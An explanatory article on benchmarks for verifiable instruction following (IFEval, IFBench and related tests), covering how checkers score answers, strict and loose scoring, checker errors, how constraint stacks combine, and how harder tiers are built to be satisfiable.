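# Measuring how well language models follow verifiable format constraints with easy and hard test tiers

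## Constraints that a program can check

Instruction following means how well a language model does what a request asks. Most requests name a subject, and many also set rules for the form of the answer, such as a word limit, a layout, or words to use or avoid. A short program can check many of these rules from the answer alone. Since 2023, researchers have used such programs to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts that anyone can run on any model. The earliest of these benchmarks are easy for current models, so researchers now sort prompts into easier and harder groups and compare a model's scores across them.

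One prompt from the best-known benchmark asks for a rap that tells professionals how to get babies to sleep through the night. The answer must have a title inside double angle brackets, at least two passages highlighted with asterisks, and a postscript that starts with "P.P.S". A program can check all three constraints by searching for text between the brackets, counting the passages between asterisks, and looking for "P.P.S". No short program can tell whether the answer is a rap, whether it addresses professionals, or whether the advice would work, so an answer that failed in all these ways would still pass if it met the three format constraints.

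A *constraint* is a requirement on the form or wording of an answer. It is *verifiable* if a fixed program, called its *checker*, can decide from the answer's text whether the answer meets it. The constraints in one prompt form a *stack* of size *k*; the rap prompt has *k* = 3. A *tier* is a group of prompts that a test's builders intend to be about equally hard, such as an easy tier with one constraint per prompt or a hard tier with ten. Some papers call a constraint an "instruction" and a checker a "verifier".

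*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by multiplying the results of its checkers. Each checker *v* returns 1 if the answer meets its constraint and 0 if not, and the answer passes the prompt only if the product *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ equals 1. A model therefore gets no credit on a prompt for meeting two constraints out of three.

### IFEval

The rap prompt comes from IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval). Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* in November 2023, with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint in nine groups. They chose types they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use.

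*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which extends the benchmark to French, Japanese and Spanish, also counts the constraints in the original English prompts. There are 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, for a total of 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt. The 56% of prompts with a single constraint do not test combinations. The paper's counts for each type of constraint add up as follows.

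| Group | Types | Example | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Leave out certain words | 163 |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly N bullet points | 157 |
| Length | 4 | Write at least N words | 143 |
| Change of case | 3 | Use no capital letters | 89 |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase | 67 |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas | 66 |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it | 65 |
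| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript | 53 |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in a named language | 31 |

The constraint types have very unequal weight. The ban on commas appears in 66 prompts, while only 17 ask for JSON, a standard text format for structured data that software developers often request.

Zhou and colleagues built their prompts in four steps. They first added one to three random constraints to each base task, such as "write an essay". Random constraints can clash, as when one calls for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words, so they next used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find illogical prompts, and removed those. A model then rephrased each remaining prompt, because if every prompt worded a constraint identically, a good score might only show that a model can handle that wording. Finally, the researchers read and edited the prompts by hand.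 The numbers inside the constraints also vary, so one prompt may ask for 450 to 500 words and another for 350 to 400.

Zhou and colleagues tried the benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-4, with answers collected in November 2023, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, with answers collected that August. GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.89% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S did so on 43.07%. GPT-4 met 83.57% of the individual constraints, and PaLM 2 S met 55.76%. These are strict scores, based on the answers exactly as written. Loose scores, which ignore things like stray asterisks, were two to four points higher. Zhou and colleagues cautioned against reading the results as a contest because the two models differ greatly in size, but the 34-point gap on whole prompts left plenty of room to distinguish models.

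### Why programs and not judges

Before IFEval, researchers mostly relied on people or other language models to grade answers. Zhou and colleagues objected that human graders are slow and expensive, and that different graders may reach different verdicts. A model used as a judge is cheaper, but its verdicts depend on how well it judges. Some instructions, such as their example of writing in a funny tone, also have no clear standard to grade against. A program that checks constraints costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same verdict on the same answer. Other researchers can read its code to see what counts as a pass.

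Later work has measured how much a model judge can overestimate compliance. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval to create ManyIFEval and graded answers with both checkers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On prompts with five constraints, 57.4% of answers met all five according to the checkers, compared with 81.5% according to GPT-4o. On prompts with more constraints, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

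The second pair of figures matters more than the first for comparing tiers, because the judge's scores became more inflated as constraints were stacked. Constant inflation would have left the gap between an easy and a hard tier unchanged. Scores fell by 36 points according to the checkers but by 16 according to the judge, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4o would have missed more than half of the drop.

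Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Xu and colleagues had three models grade identical answers against written criteria, such as keeping up a persona, and found that swapping the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points. The ranking of the models barely changed, so using judges is reasonable where only the ranking matters. Dussolle and colleagues also worry that a judge may favour text from its own model, which is a serious problem when the same companies build the judges and the models under test.

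Checkers make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues admit that very few constraints can be verified without edge cases. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text check of the ending fails because of the added asterisks. But people can inspect this kind of error, and a programmer can fix the rule and rescore every stored answer in minutes. The larger drawback of relying on programs is that they leave out tone, accuracy and everything else that no simple rule captures.

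### How IFEval became too easy

IFEval scores rose quickly. In February 2025, Dussolle and colleagues reported English scores of 77.3% to 88.6% for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team, with seven of the eight within five points of each other. By July, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) described the benchmark as saturated in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%, roughly what GPT-4 had scored less than two years earlier.

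Part of the rise came from training on similar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that many developers make training data specifically to improve instruction following, and that the makers of Nemotron-4 340B generated theirs by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. That list has only 25 types of constraint, so a model can become very good at them without becoming much better at following format constraints in general.

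The figures from 2026 are tighter still. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a release announcement from February, gives IFEval scores for six leading models of the time:

| Model | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 |
| K2.5-1T-A32B | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 |

The six models' scores span 3.9 points on IFEval and 18.5 points on IFBench, a newer benchmark made of unfamiliar constraints. The models therefore differed in ways that IFEval scores no longer showed.

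Model size also no longer makes much difference to scores. Qwen's model card for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reports 95.0%, higher than both the 397-billion-parameter flagship and GPT-5.2. The most recent laboratory figure is for a far smaller model, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B. Its card gives 96.66%, according to the index LLM Reference, which retrieved the figure on November 6, 2026. This probably means that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models, not that LFM3-1.7B follows instructions better than the leading models of that February.

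Each of the 541 prompts is worth 0.18 percentage points. If the scores in the table are shares of prompts, the first and last models differ by 21 prompts, and GPT-5.2 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen differ by one. A score near 94% on a sample of this size has a margin of error of about two points either way, so most of the order in the table could be due to chance.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a small number of faulty prompts. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker passes only answers with fewer than six, so a model that follows the instruction fails. Another tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas, which is impossible. A handful of such prompts hardly mattered when GPT-4 was failing 125 prompts. A model that scores 95% fails only about 27, and faulty prompts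 may be a noticeable share of those.

Companies also report different IFEval scores. Amazon published the share of single constraints that its Nova Premier model met under loose scoring, which is the most generous of the four scores that Zhou and colleagues defined. GPT-4's original results differ by 8.5 points between the strictest and the most generous of those scores, more than twice the spread among the six models of February 2026. Differences between IFEval scores from different companies may therefore reflect the scoring rules as much as the models. Amazon measured instruction following in its next generation, Nova 2, with IFBench and MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations.

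### What one average leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate average doesn't show where a model fails. A model that failed all 57 of IFEval's three-constraint prompts and passed everything else would score 89.5%, only slightly below Claude 4.5 Opus in the table above. A model that failed one prompt in ten, regardless of how many constraints the prompt had, would score about the same but be a much better choice for someone whose requests usually include several constraints.

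Models also follow some types of constraint much more reliably than others. Dussolle and colleagues averaged results for eight models across the four languages and found that the models added a required postscript 97.8% of the time but produced JSON on request only 67.5% of the time. Since JSON accounts for just 17 of the 834 constraints in the English set, a developer who needs it could draw the wrong conclusion from a high overall score.

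Splitting IFEval by the number of constraints and reporting three scores does not work very well. At 90% accuracy, a score based on 57 prompts has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Harada and colleagues raise the deeper objection that IFEval's prompts with one constraint and its prompts with three involve different writing tasks. If a model does worse on prompts with more constraints, the cause may be the extra constraints or harder tasks.

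Researchers have built harder tiers in different ways. The simplest way is to add constraints. IFEval stops at three, while ManyIFEval goes up to ten and keeps the writing task the same as the number of constraints grows. For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 types of constraint that are not in IFEval. *LIFT* (2026) uses scoped constraints, which apply to only part of an answer, so test builders can nest one set of rules inside another. Xu and colleagues spread the constraints over a conversation of up to ten user turns, and the model's final answer has to meet all the constraints.

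## Writing the checkers and computing the scores

Researchers compare an easy tier with a hard one using thousands of pass-or-fail verdicts, and each verdict depends on how the checker was written. They store each test prompt with a record, hidden from the model, that names a checker and gives its settings. The *IFBench* page in the manual for EvalScope, a testing tool, shows one of these records. The model must include the word "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times. The record names one checker, `count:keywords_multiple`, and supplies it with the five words. IFBench treats this as one constraint, though another team could have written it as five. The size of a stack, *k*, therefore depends partly on how its builders divide their requirements, and two benchmarks with the same *k* may not be equally hard.

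### From a raw answer to a verdict

The first step is to isolate the final answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a banned word in that reasoning trace should not count against the answer. MERA's *IFHardBench*, a Russian-language benchmark with three to six constraints per prompt, deletes everything up to and including the first tag that closes a trace. It does not look for a matching opening tag, because the software that runs a reasoning model commonly puts that tag at the end of the prompt, so the model writes only the closing one. If the model never closes the trace, the trace stays in and the answer fails.

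Some tests also tell the model to put its final answer between tags and then check only that part. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic checkers, most of them for mathematics and code. They report that the method of extracting the answer can by itself change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The checker then normalises the text by removing differences that should not affect the verdict, such as blank lines at the end. Next it finds the part to check, which may be the whole answer, the first line for a title, or the last few words for a closing phrase. Finally it counts or matches something in that part and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

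Suppose a prompt asks for houseplants that suit a dark flat, with exactly three bullet points, at most 20 words, and "Water them sparingly." as the closing sentence. Three short checkers could judge the answer:

```
bullets(answer, n):
    hits = lines that start with "* " or "- "
    return 1 if number of hits = n, else 0

max_words(answer, n):
    words = answer split at spaces and line breaks
    return 1 if number of words ≤ n, else 0

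ends_with(answer, phrase):
    text = answer without blank space at the end
    return 1 if text ends in phrase, else 0
```

A model replies:

```
Sure, here it is:

* Snake plant: low-light champion
* ZZ plant: drought-tolerant, slow-growing
- Pothos: easy-going trailing vine

**Water them sparingly.**
```

Most people would accept this answer. The first checker finds three bullets and returns 1. The second counts 22 words and returns 0. The third also returns 0, because the text ends in two asterisks and not in a full stop. The answer fails the prompt, but other reasonable rules would have led to other verdicts:

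| Constraint | Rule in the checker | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 bullets | Asterisk or hyphen, then a space | 3 | Pass |
| | Asterisk, then a space | 2 | Fail |
| | Any line starting with an asterisk or hyphen | 4 | Fail |
| At most 20 words | Anything between spaces | 22 | Fail |
| | The same, without free-standing marks | 19 | Pass |
| | Hyphenated words split in two, marks ignored | 23 | Fail |
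| Closing sentence | Exact match | Ends in asterisks | Fail |
| | Match after removing asterisks | Ends in the sentence | Pass |

The simplest way to count words is to split the text at spaces. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), a study of how models handle exact word counts, uses this method, so "drought-tolerant" counts as one word, and so does a bullet mark followed by a space. A difference of three or four words in the count rarely matters when the limit is 400, but it decides whether a response passes when the prompt asks for exactly 20.

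Sentences are harder to count than words. A checker that ends a sentence at every full stop finds three sentences in "Dr. Lee paid $3.50." One of the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for IFBench requires two statements for every question, so a program must split the answer into sentences before it can check the ratio. Splitting sentences more accurately usually requires outside software. EvalScope's manual lists three extra packages that IFBench needs, including the language-processing library spaCy. An update to such a library could change verdicts even if the benchmark stays the same.

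A good way to avoid these disputes is to put the counting rule in the prompt. One prompt in IFHardBench requires exactly 492 characters "counting spaces", and MERA states a convention like this wherever a constraint needs one. The prompt then includes the same rule that the checker applies, so a miss is more clearly the model's mistake.

Some rules are easy to check only because the checker ignores meaning. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, asks for words that end in "-inho", the usual ending for a small or endearing version of something. Its checker looks only at the letters, so *vinho* (wine) also counts. *CAPITU* accepts this openly because it aims to test control over the form of words, not grammar.

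Whoever writes a JSON checker has to decide whether to accept code fences, the lines of backticks that chat programs use to set off a block of code. A fence may break a program that reads the output directly, but someone reading the answer in a chat window may prefer one. IFEval's JSON prompts allow a fence. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, remove any fence before they test whether the JSON is valid. Their general policy is to be strict about what an instruction means and lenient about decoration, so they count any kind of list marker as a bullet and ignore capitalization in headings.

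### Strict and loose scoring

The checkers above use strict scoring. The loose scoring that Zhou and colleagues added to IFEval has three clean-up steps. One removes the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, another removes the first line, in case it is an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", and another removes the last line, in case it is something like "Hope it helps." Each step can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every answer, including the original. A constraint passes if at least one version passes:

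loose(answer, constraint) = 1 if any of the eight versions passes strictly, otherwise 0

The houseplant answer passes all three constraints under this rule. The original version has three bullets, dropping the first line leaves 18 words, and removing the asterisks leaves the right closing sentence. But removing the asterisks also eliminates two of the bullets, so none of the eight versions meets all three constraints at once. The answer gets full credit because the rule allows a different version for each constraint. This is more likely to happen as stacks grow and more of their constraints conflict over the same marks, so loose scoring may be more lenient on a hard tier than on an easy one.

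Zhou and colleagues also point out that an answer breaking a word limit can pass loose scoring once its first line is removed, even if that line was part of the content. They therefore present loose scores as a complement to strict scores.

Loose scoring also helps some models more than others. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on IFBench and reported both kinds of score:

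| Model | Strict (%) | Loose (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.0 | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.0 | 44.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.3 | 45.7 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 37.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 36.7 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.7 | 38.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28.3 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

Qwen3.5 27B leads Gemma 4 12B by 7 points under strict scoring and by less than 2 under loose scoring, possibly because Gemma decorates its answers more. The strict score is more useful when a program reads the output, because a search for an exact closing sentence may fail if the sentence is in bold. A person will not mind the bold, so the loose score is more useful for output that people read.

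Published scores are computed in different ways. According to its *IFBench* page, Liquid AI reports loose scores averaged over five sampled answers to each of the 300 prompts. MERA removes the reasoning trace and checks the rest exactly as written. Readers comparing an easy tier from one source with a hard tier from another need to check that both were scored the same way.

### Checking a whole schema

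An answer can be valid JSON without being the JSON the user asked for. A schema specifies which fields the output must contain and what kind of value belongs in each. Liquid AI's *IFStruct*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether models can follow schemas in JSON and YAML, a similar format.

One of its prompts asks for exactly three poetry anthologies for a regional writing contest. Each needs a title, an editor, and a list of three or four poems, and each poem needs a title, a poet, its text and a line count between 2 and 40. The output must be an object with the single key `poetry_anthology`. To check an answer, the program goes through these steps:

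1. Look for a code fence, and fail the answer if the prompt required one and it is missing, or forbade one and it is there.
2. Read the text as JSON, and fail it if that is impossible.
3. Confirm the outer key and count the anthologies.
4. Go through each anthology and confirm that it has every required field, that each value has the right type and range, and that there are no extra fields.
5. Do the same for each poem in each list.

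An answer passes only if it passes every step. The type check rejects "true" where the schema asks for a number. The checker's code needs care here because Python, the usual language for checkers, treats true and false as integers. An answer with an extra field also fails. Liquid AI argues that a model that invents fields is not following the schema, and that an unexpected field can break the program that receives the output.

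The wording of the fence rule is less clear. The poetry prompt says "No code block needed - output the JSON directly", and the validator treats this as a ban on fences. Many people would read "No code block needed" as permission to leave the fence out, so a model could fail because it misunderstood the rule.

A strict schema check can catch many wrong answers that a check for required keys alone would accept. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested two checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many artificial inputs to find those it handles wrongly. Each of ten runs gave both checkers 500 deliberately wrong tool calls, which are JSON messages in which a model asks other software to do something. The checker that only looked for the required keys accepted 87% of the calls, including some with the wrong tool name, wrong values or extra fields. The strict checker accepted none.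 The 87% depends on the mix of errors in the test, so it is not an estimate of how many bad answers from real models would get through.

Scores on IFStruct range widely. Gemma 4 31B passes 95.9% of prompts, Qwen3-8B 79.8% and Qwen3.5-4B 36.3%. Liquid AI's own 350-million-parameter model, LFM2.5-350M, rose from 21.1% to 44.9% after training on separate prompts of the same kind. It overtook the much larger Qwen3.5-4B after this narrow training, which suggests that schema following depends partly on practice and not only on general ability.

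IFStruct does not check content, so a six-line poem with a stated line count of 30 would pass. Its validator also does not yet check date formats or string lengths, or reject duplicate keys. Duplicate keys were among the faults that the careless checker missed in the fuzzing study.

### How often checkers are wrong

A program always returns the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. The usual way to find out is to have people judge a sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the program's. Anand and Chattaraj did this for a benchmark that stacks up to 20 constraints. After a pilot audit, they relaxed their rules on decoration, which reversed 8.0% of the verdicts. They then compared 19 of their 22 checkers with about 500 labels from people who hadn't seen the program's verdicts. Eighteen checkers agreed with the labels completely. The other, which checks for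 at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 answers.

Those results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Each checker had 15 to 31 labels, and a checker that is wrong 9% of the time would still get all 31 right about one time in twenty. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that they still need to do a fuller audit, with 100 labels for each constraint. They only spot-checked the remaining three checkers.

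The audit also revealed a bug in the checker for one constraint, which requires a title of at most ten words on the first line. If an answer began with a code fence, the checker counted the line of backticks as a short title and passed it. A model has little reason to begin with a fence when asked only for a title, but often will when it must also return JSON or wrap its whole answer in a fence. Such a bug can go unnoticed in an easy tier and distort the scores of a hard one, so audits need to include answers to large stacks. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the checker and rescored their stored answers without rerunning the models.

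Yuan (2026) had to make a much larger correction in *Logical AI OS*, which tested four small models on 329 Chinese prompts. Among constraints that depend on the answer's structure, more than half of the original checkers' "fail" verdicts were wrong. Yuan also stopped counting punctuation towards length. The table gives the number of prompts passed when the original and corrected checkers scored the same answers.

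| Model | First checkers | Corrected checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 160 | 167 |
| 7B | 186 | 209 |
| 14B | 192 | 215 |
| 7B reasoning model | 141 | 170 |

The reasoning model's score rose by almost 9 percentage points, although its responses were unchanged. It went from 19 prompts behind the 3B model to three ahead. A lead of three prompts out of 329 is too small to be meaningful, but the original gap would have looked like evidence that the reasoning model was worse at following instructions.

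The best-known benchmarks contain bugs too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* also lists an IFEval prompt that asks for at least four "#" signs, but whose checker could only count the letters a to z. Another prompt asks for at least five sections, but its checker accepts exactly five, so a model that writes six fails despite following the prompt. The longest list covers 29 prompts that ask for all capitals or all lowercase. Their checkers also require English, which the prompts never mention. This probably changes few verdicts, since models normally answer an English request in English.

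Xu and colleagues found that IFBench's checker for nested bullets fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet mark, even one used to bold a word, so they left that constraint out of ComplexIF. After they updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code, the stored reference answers for three of their 1,245 tasks stopped passing. They kept the three tasks and counted them as failures for every model, which lowers each model's score by at most a quarter of a point. A larger update could affect scores more, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced it.

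Rewriting a benchmark's code can introduce errors. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, but the documentation for context_bench's *IFEvalChecker*, another team's version of the IFEval checkers, lists only 19 as supported. The program counts any constraint of an unsupported type as satisfied, so its scores can be too high with no sign of the problem in the output.

Most of the errors people find in rule-based checkers are rejections of good answers. Gupta and Joshi report this for mathematics, where one checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation were the most common cause.

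Builders can test for both kinds of error before they release a benchmark. MERA runs every checker on a stored answer that should pass, then damages the answer on purpose and confirms that the checker rejects it. A constraint that no model ever meets may also have a broken checker. In ComplexIF, 12 of the 14 models failed all 369 attempts to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with A to Z in order. The other two, both Gemini models, passed six times between them, so the task is possible but very hard.

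### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a test has *N* prompts, and prompt *i* has *k*ᵢ constraints. Let *v*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 if not. The two main scores are:

prompt-level accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ₁ × *v*ᵢ₂ × … × *v*ᵢₖᵢ)

constraint-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *k*ᵢ)

Prompt-level accuracy, also called task-level or sample pass rate, is the share of answers that meet every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy, also called follow rate or instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. Each can be computed with strict or loose verdicts, which gives the four scores that IFEval reports.

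MERA instead calculates constraint-level accuracy by averaging the share of constraints met in each prompt, so a prompt with three constraints counts as much as one with six. For example, in a test with two prompts, a model might miss the only constraint in the first and meet eight of the nine in the second. IFEval's formula would give 8 out of 10, or 80%, while MERA's would give the average of 0% and 89%, or 44%. Prompt-level accuracy would be 0%, because neither answer meets every constraint.

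Prompt-level accuracy is the better main score for a developer whose software needs every constraint met, since an answer that breaks one constraint may be as useless as one that breaks five. Constraint-level accuracy helps diagnose failures because it distinguishes a model that nearly succeeds from one that misses almost every constraint.

Neither score shows whether a model has a blind spot for a particular type of constraint. MERA therefore adds a balance score, which combines the pass rates of all types in a geometric mean. With *T* types and pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₜ:

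balance score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*T*)

The geometric mean gives every constraint type equal weight, however often it appears, and is lower when results are uneven. If a model always meets four types but meets the fifth only 40% of the time, its ordinary average is 0.88 and its geometric mean is 0.83. A model that meets each of the five types 88% of the time would score 0.88 on both.

The effect shrinks when there are many types. IFHardBench has 61, and if a model's pass rate is 0.9 on 60 of them and 0.1 on the other, the geometric mean is still 0.87. Although a low balance score indicates a problem, a model with a high score can still be very weak on one type, and the separate pass rates are needed to identify that type.

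### Predicting the score of a stack

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, it is natural to expect good results on a prompt with ten. The *independence prediction* gives the score to expect if failures are independent, meaning that missing one constraint makes the model neither more nor less likely to miss another. It multiplies the pass rates:

predicted prompt-level accuracy = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

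If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all the constraints in a ten-constraint prompt 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. At 80% per constraint, it meets all the constraints in a five-constraint prompt 0.80⁵ = 33% of the time. A hard tier with more constraints per prompt can therefore score much lower than an easy tier even if combining constraints doesn't make any one of them harder to meet.

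The 33% ceiling described in MERA holds only if failures are independent. Five constraints that are each met 80% of the time would all be met on 80% of prompts if the failures fell on the same prompts, and on none if the failures were spread so that every prompt had exactly one. For ten constraints that are each met 95% of the time, the possible range is 50% to 95%.

Checker errors multiply in the same way. If each checker wrongly fails 2% of good answers, independently of the others, a perfect model scores 98% on prompts with one constraint and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% on prompts with ten. The checkers alone would cause this 16-point gap between the tiers. Even a small checker error rate can therefore account for a large part of a hard tier's apparent difficulty.

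Researchers often have only an average pass rate, and predictions from an average can be wrong in either direction:

| Situation, with five constraints per prompt | Average rate | Prediction from the average | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint at 0.4 and four at 1.0 | 0.88 | 53% | 40% |
| Half the prompts at 1.0 and half at 0.6 | 0.80 | 33% | 54% |

In the top row, the model always meets four constraints and meets the fifth 40% of the time, so it meets all five 40% of the time. Using the average rate for every constraint predicts 0.88⁵ = 53%. For a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal, so this kind of prediction is always too high when the rates differ. Multiplying the five separate rates gives the correct 40%.

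In the bottom row, the five constraints are equally hard, but the prompts differ in difficulty. The model always succeeds on the easy half. On the difficult half, it meets each constraint 60% of the time and all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the overall score is the average of 100% and 8%, or 54%. Raising the average rate of 0.80 to the fifth power gives only 33%, because that calculation assumes the failures are spread evenly across prompts, when they all fall on the difficult half. Separate rates for each constraint do not help, since all five are 0.80. To correct the prediction, a researcher needs to know how the failures are distributed over prompts.

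Real results show this kind of clustering. Xu and colleagues compared 14 models with the independence prediction, and all of them scored higher than predicted, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They think this happens because some tasks make every constraint hard to meet. But differences between constraints push scores down, and the two effects can cancel out. A score that matches a prediction from the average is therefore weak evidence that failures are independent.

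It also matters where the pass rates come from. If they come from prompts with a single constraint, a shortfall in the stack can reveal that constraints interfere with each other. Rates measured inside the stack have already absorbed some of that interference, so they can hide it. Anand and Chattaraj used single-constraint rates to study 231 pairs, and defined the interaction of a pair as follows:

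interaction = (share of answers that meet both) − *p*₁ × *p*₂

A negative value means that the two constraints hold together less often than their separate rates predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always succeeded when a prompt asked only for exactly five bullets or only for a section with at least two assumptions. When a prompt asked for both, it never met both, probably because it listed its assumptions as extra bullets. The interaction was therefore −1, the lowest possible value.

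## Building stacks that can be satisfied and sorting them into tiers

A stack is *satisfiable* if at least one answer meets every constraint in it. If no such answer exists, every model fails the prompt, however well it follows instructions. Suppose a model passes 90% of an easy tier and 70% of the satisfiable prompts in a hard tier. If one in five hard prompts is impossible, the model's hard-tier score falls to 56%, and the test builders' mistakes have widened the gap between the tiers from 20 points to 34.

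Impossible prompts shrink the score differences between models. If 20% of prompts are impossible, two models that pass 80% and 60% of the satisfiable prompts would score 64% and 48% overall, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 16. The effect is usually largest in the tiers meant to be hardest, because larger stacks have more constraints that can conflict.

Reading the prompts is not enough to prevent impossible stacks. IFEval's prompts were edited by hand, but they still included the impossible prompt about commas. Newer tests add automatic safeguards. Some use rules that reject known conflicts. Others store a *witness* with each prompt, which is an answer that meets the whole stack, or keep a prompt only if a strong model has solved it.

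### Building one stack by hand

Suppose the task is to write a note telling neighbours that the lift will be out of order on Monday. A first draft of the stack has five constraints: three paragraphs of two sentences each, at least six words in every sentence, at most 30 words in total, both "lift" and "Monday" included, and no letter "u".

Suppose a stack requires three paragraphs of two sentences each, at least six words per sentence, and at most 30 words in total. The six sentences need at least 36 words, so the stack can't be satisfied. A program that checks constraints only in pairs would miss this, because any two of the three are compatible.

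Raising the limit to 40 words makes the stack satisfiable, with four words to spare. Lowering the minimum to five words per sentence would also work, but then every sentence would need exactly five words. Both versions have *k* = 5, but the second is probably much harder.

With the limit at 40, this note is a witness:

The lift will stop on Monday while an engineer replaces the motor. She will start at nine and expects to finish by three. You'll need to take the stairs that day, but you can ask me if anything needs carrying.

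| Constraint | First draft | After repair | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs of two sentences | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Words in each sentence | At least 6 | At least 6 | 6 |
| Words in total | At most 30 | At most 40 | 36 |
| Required words | "lift", "Monday" | "lift", "Monday" | Both present |
| Banned letter | "u" | "u" | Absent |

The ban on "u" rules out "you", "our" and even "out of order", the request's own wording. It's hard to tell from the list of constraints alone how awkward that will be, so it helps to write the witness before releasing the prompt.

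### Rules that reject conflicts

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, describes a detailed set of compatibility rules. Her test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, draws stacks of up to 12 constraints at random from 36 types. A program checks each draw for conflicts and replaces any draw that fails. It looks for several kinds of conflict:

- Some pairs can never hold together, such as a demand for numbers written in digits and a ban on digits.
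- A required word may break another constraint. "Algorithm" has nine letters, so it cannot appear in an answer whose words may have at most eight.
- Lengths may not fit. Six sentences of at least ten words need 60 words, so they cannot fit into an answer of exactly 50.
- A constraint may set a count without stating it. If the first letters of the sentences must spell DREAM, the answer has five sentences, which is too few for three paragraphs of at least two sentences each.

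*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) handles lengths more generally. It has constraints on parts of an answer, such as a headline. For each part, a program tracks the minimum and maximum possible number of characters, words, sentences and paragraphs. Each constraint can raise a minimum or lower a maximum. For example, one headline must contain "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters. The two words and a space between them take up 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 characters, so the minimum is 13 and the maximum is 60. If a minimum exceeds its maximum, the program rejects the stack.

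The program also converts limits from one unit to another, assuming 3 to 8 characters per word, 3 to 40 words per sentence and 1 to 8 sentences per paragraph. A limit of 20 words therefore implies a limit of 160 characters, so a stack that also requires 200 characters would fail the check. The program repeats these steps until none of the limits change.

Mao and Chen base these ratios on readability studies. The ratios keep the requested texts fairly natural, but they also rule out some stacks that have valid answers. For example, a text can fit ten sentences into 20 words ("Birds sing. Dogs bark."), but it would average two words per sentence, below the minimum of three.

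Rejections rise steeply with the size of the stack. The table compares Vasileva's estimates with a simple calculation that assumes every pair of constraints has the same chance *p* of conflicting. A stack of *k* constraints contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of draws that survive would be (1 − *p*) raised to that power.

| *k* | Pairs in the stack | Possible combinations | Draws rejected | Calculation with *p* = 6.2% |
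|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 58,905 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.9 million | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 30 million | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 254 million | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 1.25 billion | 98% | 99% |

The calculation fits closely, although real conflicts are concentrated in certain types. Even a 6% chance of conflict per pair makes about 98% of random stacks of 12 unusable. The remaining 2% still includes about 24 million combinations, which is plenty for prompts, but these combinations are unusual.

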